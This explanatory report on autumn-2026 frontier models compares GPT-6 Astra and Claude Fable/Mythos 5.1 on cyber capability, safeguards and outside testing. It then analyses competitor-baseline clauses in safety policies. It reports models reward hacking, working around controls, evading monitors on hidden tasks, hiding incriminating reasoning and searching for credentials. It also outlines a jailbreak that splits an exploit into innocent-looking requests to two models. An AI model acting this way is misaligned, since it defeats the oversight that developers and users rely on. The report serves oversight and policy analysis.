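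Google and Meta are even harder to rank. Help Net Security's September list of such incidents names only OpenAI and Anthropic, but a short public record could mean that a developer's models behave well, that fewer of its agents have internet access, that its tests are better isolated, or that the search for incidents was less thorough. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% on reward hacking is a reason not to assume that Google's models behave well.

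## The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models of autumn 2026: what outsiders could test and read

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies published long system cards, but most outside testers examined only one company's model, so there is little evidence for comparing the companies' models on equal terms.

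The models were close in general ability. Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, a small but probably real difference. Anthropic has its own version of the index, based on internal test results, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at 162 on that version, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. The order of two models can be more certain than either score, because the scores are based on many of the same tests, but an 11-point interval is a reason not to give much weight to a two-point lead.

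### One benchmark, two ways of scoring

OpenAI and Anthropic used some of the same cyberattack benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI reports a score of 100% for Astra, while Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 built a full working exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%.

Much of that gap could come from the scoring. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any of them succeeded, while Anthropic's 54% counts every run separately. If Mythos 5.1 had an independent 54% chance on every attempt, the share of flaws it would exploit at least once in five attempts would be

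1 − 0.46^5 ≈ 98%.

The real share would probably be lower, because a model that fails to exploit a flaw once is likely to fail again. The set-ups also differed. In half of Anthropic's runs, the software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. OpenAI warns that Astra's score may be inflated because the model had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another it recalled in the same engine.

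ExploitGym, a set of 869 real flaws, doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic limited its runs to two or six hours, while OpenAI limited tokens and set no time limit. In Anthropic's runs, the same model built each exploit and judged whether it used the intended flaw. Business Standard reported that Anthropic warned in November that AI judges can favour models from their own developer.

### Critical at OpenAI, Tier 1 at Anthropic

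In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level on its cyber scale. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

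- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal.

The strongest published evidence comes from OpenAI's own experts, who had Astra attack a web browser and the core of an operating system. They supplied source code and standard tools and watched for safety problems, but gave no advice. OpenAI reports that Astra, working with up to 64 subagents, had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

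GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on such software in OpenAI's earlier tests, so this is a large advance. But the definition requires success against many hardened systems, and OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system. The security company Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the capabilities the company observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

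Both findings could be right, because OpenAI let dozens of subagents work for more than a day, while Irregular may have used smaller budgets or a stricter definition of "fully hardened". OpenAI also had good reason not to wait for more examples, because it requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

Anthropic sorts models into two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can run entire operations by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay inside a network. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, although it considers the model its strongest yet at cyberattack and thinks the model is approaching Tier 2.

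OpenAI might well have called Mythos 5.1 Critical under its own definition, so the labels alone don't show that Astra is far more dangerous. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can be Critical just by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, without running a whole operation. In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, which sounds a lot like OpenAI's first condition. Mythos 5.1 is better at hacking than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic says it has "yet to see novel offensive capability" from it, so Anthropic must mean more by that phrase than exploiting a new flaw.

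### Who could use the models, and with what safeguards

Like the later 5.2 pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters, and anyone can use Fable. A probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate AI model. Their combined results determine whether it is blocked. When it is, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic says the filters fired consistently across its cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. The filters let anyone search source code for flaws, because that mostly helps defenders, but block the same search in compiled programs, a technique attackers use more.

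Only vetted people and organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly. At launch, Anthropic accepted life scientists and planned to add cybersecurity users soon afterwards. But all Claude Enterprise customers could use Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest fixes. Many more organisations could therefore benefit from the model's cyber skills than could use the model directly, though only through a product built for defence.

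OpenAI released Astra with its advanced cyber abilities restricted. It planned to give a small group of testers access to those abilities first, then more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It trained the model to refuse more harmful cyber requests and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. A separate monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems to involve unauthorised activity. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially during long agent runs.

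| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classification | Critical, the highest level | Tier 1, the lower of two |
| General access | Astra, with advanced cyber work restricted | Fable 5.1 |
| Restricted access | Small test group, then Daybreak Blue | Mythos 5.1, for vetted users |
| Blocked cyber request | The model refuses, or a filter or monitor stops it | Opus 4.8 usually answers instead |
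| Outside testers | AISI, Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan | METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan |

The published safeguard tests don't show which system is harder to break, because they covered different protections. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures measure the model's own refusals, not the filters and monitoring that customers also face. Anthropic's outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 with its filters on. One of them, Trajectory Labs, found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

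Trajectory Labs' testers divided attacks into requests that looked innocent, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility. In four sessions they built a working exploit by getting the most dangerous steps from a second, weaker model, which a refusal rate would miss. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 added little in these sessions, but Anthropic would need to run the same tasks with only the weaker models to confirm this.

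### What the companies said about their models' conduct

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the most intelligent and best aligned model in the world. The main evidence in OpenAI's system card compares Astra with its own GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks in a simulation and counted flags for more serious misconduct. Astra received 34 and Sol 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't help rank Astra against Claude. Astra did receive more flags than Sol for one kind of misconduct, searching for credentials.

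Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around its controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or individual outputs from the model. Astra's 34 flags come to about 0.06% of tasks, which looks worse. But an agent can produce many completions in a single task. With 100 completions per task, and an independent 0.01% chance of a problem in each, the share of tasks with a problem would be

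1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 1%.

The figures don't show which model misbehaved more often, because Anthropic's true rate could be far below its upper bound of 0.01% and the two companies were looking for different kinds of misconduct.

Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own conduct as "very low". It raised the rating to "low" after the summer's incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Both companies reported that their newest models were harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In one set of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning switched off completed hidden tasks without detection in 22% of runs.

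These admissions go against the companies' interests, so they are probably trustworthy about what they cover. Outside tests are still needed, because AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order from OpenAI's own tests.

### What changed in November

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later. Each company chose tests on which its own model led. According to The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 and 42.8% for the original GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work.

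The more important change for risk was that a much cheaper model reached Critical cyber capability. Both GPT-6.2 models are Critical, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and OpenAI recommends Sol for everyday work. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of the original Astra's price. Less than eleven weeks after releasing its first Critical model in September, OpenAI was selling one at that price. OpenAI still restricts high-risk cyber requests and plans to support approved defensive research through Daybreak, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. The low price makes those restrictions more important, because an attacker who got past them could afford many more attempts.

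GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The original Astra scored below OpenAI's indicative threshold on a test of finding bugs in the company's research experiments.

Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 but recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more software flaws than Mythos 5.1 on one internal test, but was roughly level with Opus 5.5 at finding flaws on Anthropic's other tests. Restricting Mythos 5.2 therefore does little to keep this skill from attackers unless the safeguards on Opus 5.5 also hold.

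Anthropic also loosened Fable's filters, which block about 55% fewer requests in version 5.2 than in 5.1. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through either the life sciences or the cyber programme. The new models may also be harder to evaluate. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that, according to Anthropic, they more often express suspicion of being tested than any of its other recent models do.

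### Who tested which model

AISI tested Astra before its release but did not have pre-release access to Mythos 5.1. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

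On 22 September, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, but only weeks earlier AISI had tested Astra before its release. Neither company had responded to ITPro when it published. AISI later tested Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic had not permanently excluded AISI.

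American officials may have the comparison that outsiders lack if they tested both companies' models in the same way. But CAISI's detailed public reports from 2026 are about Chinese open-weight models. NIST, its parent agency, lists an April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July. Those models are easier to report on because CAISI can download them instead of depending on the developer for access. If results on Astra and Mythos 5.1 stayed inside the government, they could inform official decisions but wouldn't help a hospital choosing a model or a regulator in another country.

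Private testers filled some of the gaps. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, could see its reasoning, and studied how far it could automate AI research. It found the model especially good at tasks with a clear score to improve, but below expert level where the work needed judgement. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It said its work was not meant to check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

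Gray Swan had access to models from both companies. It ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and it worked with OpenAI on tests of Astra's resistance to hidden instructions. Even a tester with access to both companies' models can't compare them if each company hires it to test something different.

### What a shared tester adds

When two organisations test two different models, the gap between the scores reflects differences between the testers as well as the models. One tester may have a better harness or a larger token budget. Running more attempts reduces random error but doesn't remove the differences between testers.

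Testers can partly correct for this if both also test the same older model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tester gives Model H a score of 60 and the older model 40. Another tester gives Model J a score of 75 and the older model 60. Model J looks 15 points better, but compared with the older model, Model H leads by

(60 − 40) − (75 − 60) = 5 points.

This works only if each tester's methods raise or lower all models' scores by the same amount. It also increases random error, because the result depends on four scores instead of two. If each score has a standard error of 8 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the final difference is 16 points, compared with about 11 for a direct comparison by one tester, so a five-point lead would mean little in either case.

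If one model does much worse on a task, a shared tester can also check whether it refused, ran out of tokens or lacked the skill, and then check the other model in the same way. Readers of two separate reports usually can't do this, because the reports contain mostly totals.

### What stays hidden even from testers with access

The model that outsiders test may differ from the one customers get. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of Astra, and Anthropic says outside evaluators may test different versions of its models, with or without safety training. Further training before release can change how a model behaves or what it refuses. The public documents also change. In the weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test and removed a chart comparing models.

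Safeguard settings create a similar problem. Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, so the results don't show what a Fable customer can do. OpenAI notes that some of its published cyber results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access instead of the default product. To estimate risk from these results, an outsider would need to know how many people use each setting and how carefully the company vets them.

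Companies also keep some of their reasoning private. OpenAI's leaders relied on an internal report about Astra's safeguards when they approved the release, but the public account is only a summary of that report. Anthropic redacts many of its early indicators of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR used a source of information about Mythos 5.1 that it could not disclose. As with the biology tests, some of this secrecy is sensible, but readers have to trust the conclusions without being able to follow the argument.

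Account monitoring is even harder to test from outside. An attacker can divide a job among several accounts, sessions and products so that each piece looks harmless. OpenAI includes this in its threat model for Astra, and Trajectory Labs' sessions show how it might work. A tester with a few weeks of access can find out whether the model answers each piece, but can't easily find out how long the company would take to connect the pieces and ban everyone involved.

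Some customers don't want the developer to keep their data. According to Denar.mk, Fable 5.2 can be used with zero data retention through a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This protects confidential business information, but a developer that keeps no record of conversations can't search them later for patterns of misuse. How much this weakens protection against misuse depends on what the system catches during the conversation.

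### Why more misuse reports can mean better detection

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they find, and it is tempting to conclude that the company with more cases has the riskier model. But

reported cases = actual cases × share detected.

In this invented example, Company Q reports more misuse than Company P even though it has only a quarter as much:

| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
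| Actual cases | 200 | 50 |
| Share detected | 10% | 60% |
| Reported cases | 20 | 30 |

A ranking based on these reports would also reward Company P for investigating less thoroughly. If customers or regulators relied on the ranking, every company would have a reason to cut its investigations team.

An auditor could estimate the share of cases a company detects by opening accounts that imitate attackers, with only a few senior staff at the company aware of the test. If Company Q caught 30 of 50 such accounts, its estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. Its 30 reported cases would then suggest between 41 and 65 actual cases. Real attackers may hide better than the auditor does, which would make the true number higher, but a rough estimate is still better than assuming that both companies catch everything.

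It can also be unclear which company's misuse figures should include a case. Mediasat reports that in August, hackers used the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies by telling it that the attack wasn't real. Cursor's users can choose among several developers' models. The model's developer, the company behind Cursor and the victims may each see only part of such an attack, and a developer could leave it out of its misuse report without hiding anything.

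### Company ratings as a substitute

Customers who can't compare the models directly may turn to ratings of the companies. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades each company's overall safety, and the institute has used model benchmark results as well as company promises. But Anthropic gets a single grade for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so the grade doesn't reflect the difference in access between them. That difference could matter more to the risk than any difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies.

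The study mentioned earlier, which scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, is even less direct evidence about the models. The median score was only 18%. A company could raise its score by publishing a more detailed policy without changing any of its filters. It could also score badly while selling a model too weak to do much harm.

These ratings are better evidence of how a company is likely to handle a problem. A company with clear rules and outside oversight is probably more likely to notice a dangerous result and tell people about it. That is a good reason to trust its system card a little more, but the rating can't replace the test results.

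### What new duties and pledges could reveal

Some of the missing information may reach regulators. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers its obligations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under the EU code, developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. The office could read OpenAI's report alongside Anthropic's, including details that the public versions omit. This would help it apply the code's rule on "similarly safe" models. But if the companies tested their models differently, the office would have the same difficulty comparing the results as any other reader, unless it ran its own tests.

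California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require an independent audit. A state law requiring one could let an auditor find out how often identity checks fail, how quickly the company bans attackers and whether the released model matches the tested one. An audit that only checked whether the paperwork was complete would reveal much less.

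In September, Anthropic also made a voluntary pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could read unredacted results and follow a model from its last tests to its release. If one organisation worked inside both companies, it could also compare their models directly, which nobody did with Astra and Mythos 5.1.

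On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Even if an auditor confirms that a company follows its own controls, those controls may be too weak for a model with Astra's abilities. How much the public learns from either pledge will depend on whether the outsiders can publish results the companies would prefer to keep private.

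## Rules that depend on a rival's model

Some developers' safety rules depend on the kind of comparison that outsiders struggled to make between Astra and Mythos 5.1. If a rival has a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, a company's policy may let it weaken its own, or may no longer require it to delay a release.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a policy brief from the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), looked at the thirteen safety frameworks that developers had published by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, explicitly or implicitly used competitors' models as a baseline for marginal risk. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

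### What the clauses allow

| Developer and date of the policy | What a rival's model can change | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether Anthropic has promised to delay a model that could automate AI research | If marginal risk plays a major role in going ahead, Anthropic's board and its trust must approve |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires for a High or Critical model | No meaningful rise in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's |
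| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | How well the company protects a model's weights | Public models with weaker security have much the same capabilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical at all | The harmful scenario could happen without this particular model |

OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released, or is developing, a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It can then adjust its own safeguards only in the field where the rival's are weaker, so a rival's weak cyber filters wouldn't justify looser biology filters.

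Google DeepMind's clause used to be broader. In February 2025, the company said that whether it followed its protocols at all might depend on whether others in the field did the same. It removed that line in September but kept the one about protecting model weights.

Meta's rule differs because it affects the classification itself. Taken literally, it means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical, since attackers could carry out the same plan with the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice. Microsoft and Amazon word their rules more vaguely. Both compare a model with tools that are already available, and Microsoft explicitly includes open-weight models among those tools.

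Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

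GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had also promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protection in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make known weapons, so a careless rival is no reason to drop those. Promises to delay a model cover only "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model, if necessary, in two situations:

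- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. In that case it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

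If Anthropic has no clear lead, a single careless competitor releases it from the second promise. The promise also doesn't apply if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, OpenAI's usual safeguards stay in place until it has confirmed that the rival's are weaker.

thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes Anthropic for no longer committing to hold back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". The commitment can also lapse if Anthropic loses its lead before anyone else has released such a model. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must still publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. Where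 marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

The person who led the rewrite argues in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its promises, and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones. They also accept that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

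### Why a company might relax its safeguards

A safeguard against misuse prevents harm only if it stops someone who can't get equally good help elsewhere, such as from a rival's model. Even when it prevents no harm, it takes money and engineering time to build, and it blocks honest biologists and security staff. Customers who are tired of refusals may also move to a less careful rival, so that more people use the less protected model.

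The case for such rules is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight and anyone can run it without its refusals. If most attackers already have a capable model of this kind, a hosted model with the same skills can prevent little additional harm by refusing.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

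The two arguments need different evidence. A company that relaxes its filters has to show that attackers can get the same help elsewhere, while one that refuses to pause has to show that its presence at the frontier makes rivals' models safer, or at least does more good than its own model does harm.

Other industries rarely accept the first argument. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators use comparisons, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Biosecurity researchers sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories face much stricter oversight than AI companies.

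### Three things a company has to establish

Before relaxing its safeguards, a company has to establish that the rival's model has reached the relevant capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that matching them wouldn't meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the companies' frameworks didn't explain how the companies would establish any of this.

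Companies struggle to classify even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and a rival's model is harder to judge. The rival's published scores may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. A company can buy access to the rival's product, but it usually can't switch off the safeguards to test what the model can do. It also can't rely on the rival's label, because each company has its own definitions. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may relax its own safeguards in the mistaken belief that attackers already have a comparable alternative.

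A company could establish that a badly protected rival model has weaker safeguards much more easily than it could compare two well-protected models. Outsiders can't easily observe account monitoring or internal controls, and the lack of one particular filter proves little because two companies can reach the same level of protection by different methods. But outsiders can sometimes show that a model lacks common defences, as FAR.AI did with its hundreds of jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini.

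The company making the comparison also has a financial interest in the result. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', especially under commercial pressure.

Total risk is the hardest of the three to establish. OpenAI's policy rules out a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's older policy referred to a "small" increase, but neither company gave a number. Even a company that knew everything about both models would also need to know which attackers could get help from each one.

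### When a second weak model adds attackers

In the invented example from the beginning, Model A helps 200 of 1,000 would-be attackers and raises each one's chance of success by 2 percentage points, which leads to 4 extra successes. Suppose Model B is equally capable and now also open to everyone, but its safeguards stop every attacker. Its developer then weakens them to Model A's level, so 20% of attackers get past them.

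The number of people who newly get help is

800 × *s*,

where 800 is the number whom Model A doesn't help and *s* is the share of them who get past Model B's safeguards. If the people who get past Model B are the same 200 who already use Model A, *s* is zero and nobody new gets help. If success on one model is independent of success on the other, *s* is 20% and 160 more people get help. If the two groups don't overlap at all, it is 200 more.

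The existing 200 could also benefit from a second model. Suppose someone who can use both models gains 3 percentage points instead of 2.

| After Model B's safeguards weaken | Attackers with help | Extra successes if combining doesn't help | Extra successes if combining helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 200 attackers | 200 | 4 | 6 |
| Independent success | 360 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| No overlap | 400 | 8 | 8 |

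The first row is the only case in which the developer can say that relaxing its safeguards does no harm, and even then only if combining the models doesn't help. All three cases are compatible with the same test result, a 20% pass rate on each model, so the developer can't tell from a jailbreak benchmark which case applies.

Several things could keep the groups apart. One is that some attackers may know about Model B, which is famous, but not know that Model A would help them. If they try only Model B, its safeguards are the only obstacle they face, even though Model A is equally capable.

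The difficulty of switching models has a similar effect. Signing up for another hosted model is usually easy, but running a large open-weight one is not. Someone who uses Model B for ordinary work may have connected it to their files and tools, which makes switching harder. The harder it is to switch, the less Model A's weakness is a reason to accept one in Model B.

Safeguards can also have different gaps. Getting past them depends partly on an attacker's skill, which would make the groups of people who succeed against each model overlap. It also depends partly on luck and on which attacks each developer has prepared for, which would make the groups more independent. A developer could try the same jailbreaks on both models to see how far their weaknesses overlap, but that wouldn't show which people know those methods or try both models.

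The last column of the table depends on whether models have complementary strengths. Williams and colleagues think using two risky models together would probably bring some additional benefit, and cite a 2024 paper by Jones and colleagues on misusing combinations of safe models. Trajectory Labs' testers combined Claude Fable 5.1 with a weaker model in this way, but their sessions don't show how much the combination added.

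The argument for relaxing gets stronger as the rival's model helps more attackers. If Model A already helped 950 of the 1,000, Model B could add at most 50 people, and only 10 if its success were independent of Model A's. A developer that relies on this argument should estimate how many attackers use the alternative. The existence of an open-weight model is weak evidence of use if few attackers can run it.

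### Why accidents and loss of control add up

Accidents don't depend on whether an attacker could have used another model. Someone who gets dangerous health advice from one model is no safer because another would have given the same advice. Williams and colleagues give this example, along with help with suicide attempts and "AI psychosis", in which a model contributes to a mental health crisis.

Suppose two companies have 100 million users each. One company's model seriously harms 1 user in a million, or 100 people, and the other's harms 1 in 10 million, or 10 people. If the more careful company lowers its protection to its rival's level, its model will harm 100 people instead of 10, and the total will rise from 110 to 200, even though users could already get an equally unsafe model elsewhere.

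Loss of control adds up in almost the same way. If Model A has a probability *a* of causing such an event and Model B has an independent probability *b*, the chance of at least one event is

a + b × (1 − a).

If each model has a 1% risk, the total is 1.99%, almost double the risk from Model A alone. Ten such models would bring it to about 9.6%. Model B adds much less risk only if Model A is already likely to cause a catastrophe. If *a* were 90%, Model B would add 0.1 percentage points.

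The models might also make each other more dangerous. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. This is speculative, but in AISI's live internet test, later agents used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. If such interactions are common, the formula for independent risks underestimates the combined risk.

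Anthropic could accept this arithmetic and still defend its policy, because it argues that staying at the frontier lowers other developers' risk. Suppose a rival's model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic pauses. If Anthropic continues, its own model adds a 1% chance, but its research and example cut the rival's risk to 1.5%. The total is about 2.5%, so continuing is safer. If the rival's risk falls only to 2.5%, the total is about 3.5% and pausing is safer.

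These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how one developer's presence affects another's safety. The argument could be right, but the developer making it has a strong commercial reason to believe it. That is a good reason to require approval from people other than the executives, as Anthropic's policy does, and preferably from outsiders as well.

### How small relaxations accumulate

A company that copies a weak rival also changes the baseline for everyone else. If three more developers relaxed their models to the same 20% pass rate after Model B, and success on each model were independent, the number of attackers with help would grow like this:

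| Weakly protected models | Attackers with help | Added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | – |
| 2 | 360 | 160 |
| 3 | 488 | 128 |
| 4 | 590 | 102 |
| 5 | 672 | 82 |

Each developer could correctly say that it added fewer attackers than the one before, but together they more than tripled the total. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of gradual growth "risk creep". Risk could also rise suddenly, because several companies might relax their safeguards at once when a competitor releases a badly protected model.

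Relaxing safeguards can also make it harder to recover. Suppose that the same 200 attackers get past both models, which is the best case for Model B's developer. Before Model B's developer relaxed its safeguards, Model A's developer could have removed all the extra help to attackers by fixing its own. Afterwards, if combining the models brings no benefit, fixing only one removes none of that help, because the attackers can still use the other. Each developer can then correctly argue that the other's weakness makes acting alone ineffective, and use that as a reason not to act.

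OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this drift, since OpenAI can't weaken its safeguards all the way to the rival's level. But the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI can weaken them. A fixed baseline, such as the AI tools of 2023, would prevent the drift. The Forum objects that a developer that kept to such a standard could fall behind others that ignored it. It suggests that developers could promise to stay at least as strict as current practice and share enough information about their safeguards to allow the comparison.

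Liability could also discourage companies from relaxing their safeguards. A company that has recognised a danger and built safeguards against it can't easily claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who develops mesothelioma, a cancer, after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all the owners liable. The brief doesn't include a full legal analysis, so it is uncertain how courts would treat AI developers.

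A developer can also choose not to use the freedom its policy gives it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei called the delay proactive, not a response to a security incident, and said it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

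Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause even where its policy didn't require it. The decision shows that a leading developer can hold back for a while despite competition, but a six-week pause sacrifices much less than an indefinite one. Amodei considers voluntary commitments insufficient and wants enforceable rules for the whole frontier industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including which safeguards they use and how they test them. Common rules would let a developer make those choices without worrying that a less careful rival would benefit.

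### The EU's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, also lets a developer do less because of another model, but only if that other model is safe. A developer can't use a rival with bad safeguards to get an exemption under this test.

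The developer first needs a "safe reference model". It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattack or loss of control. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
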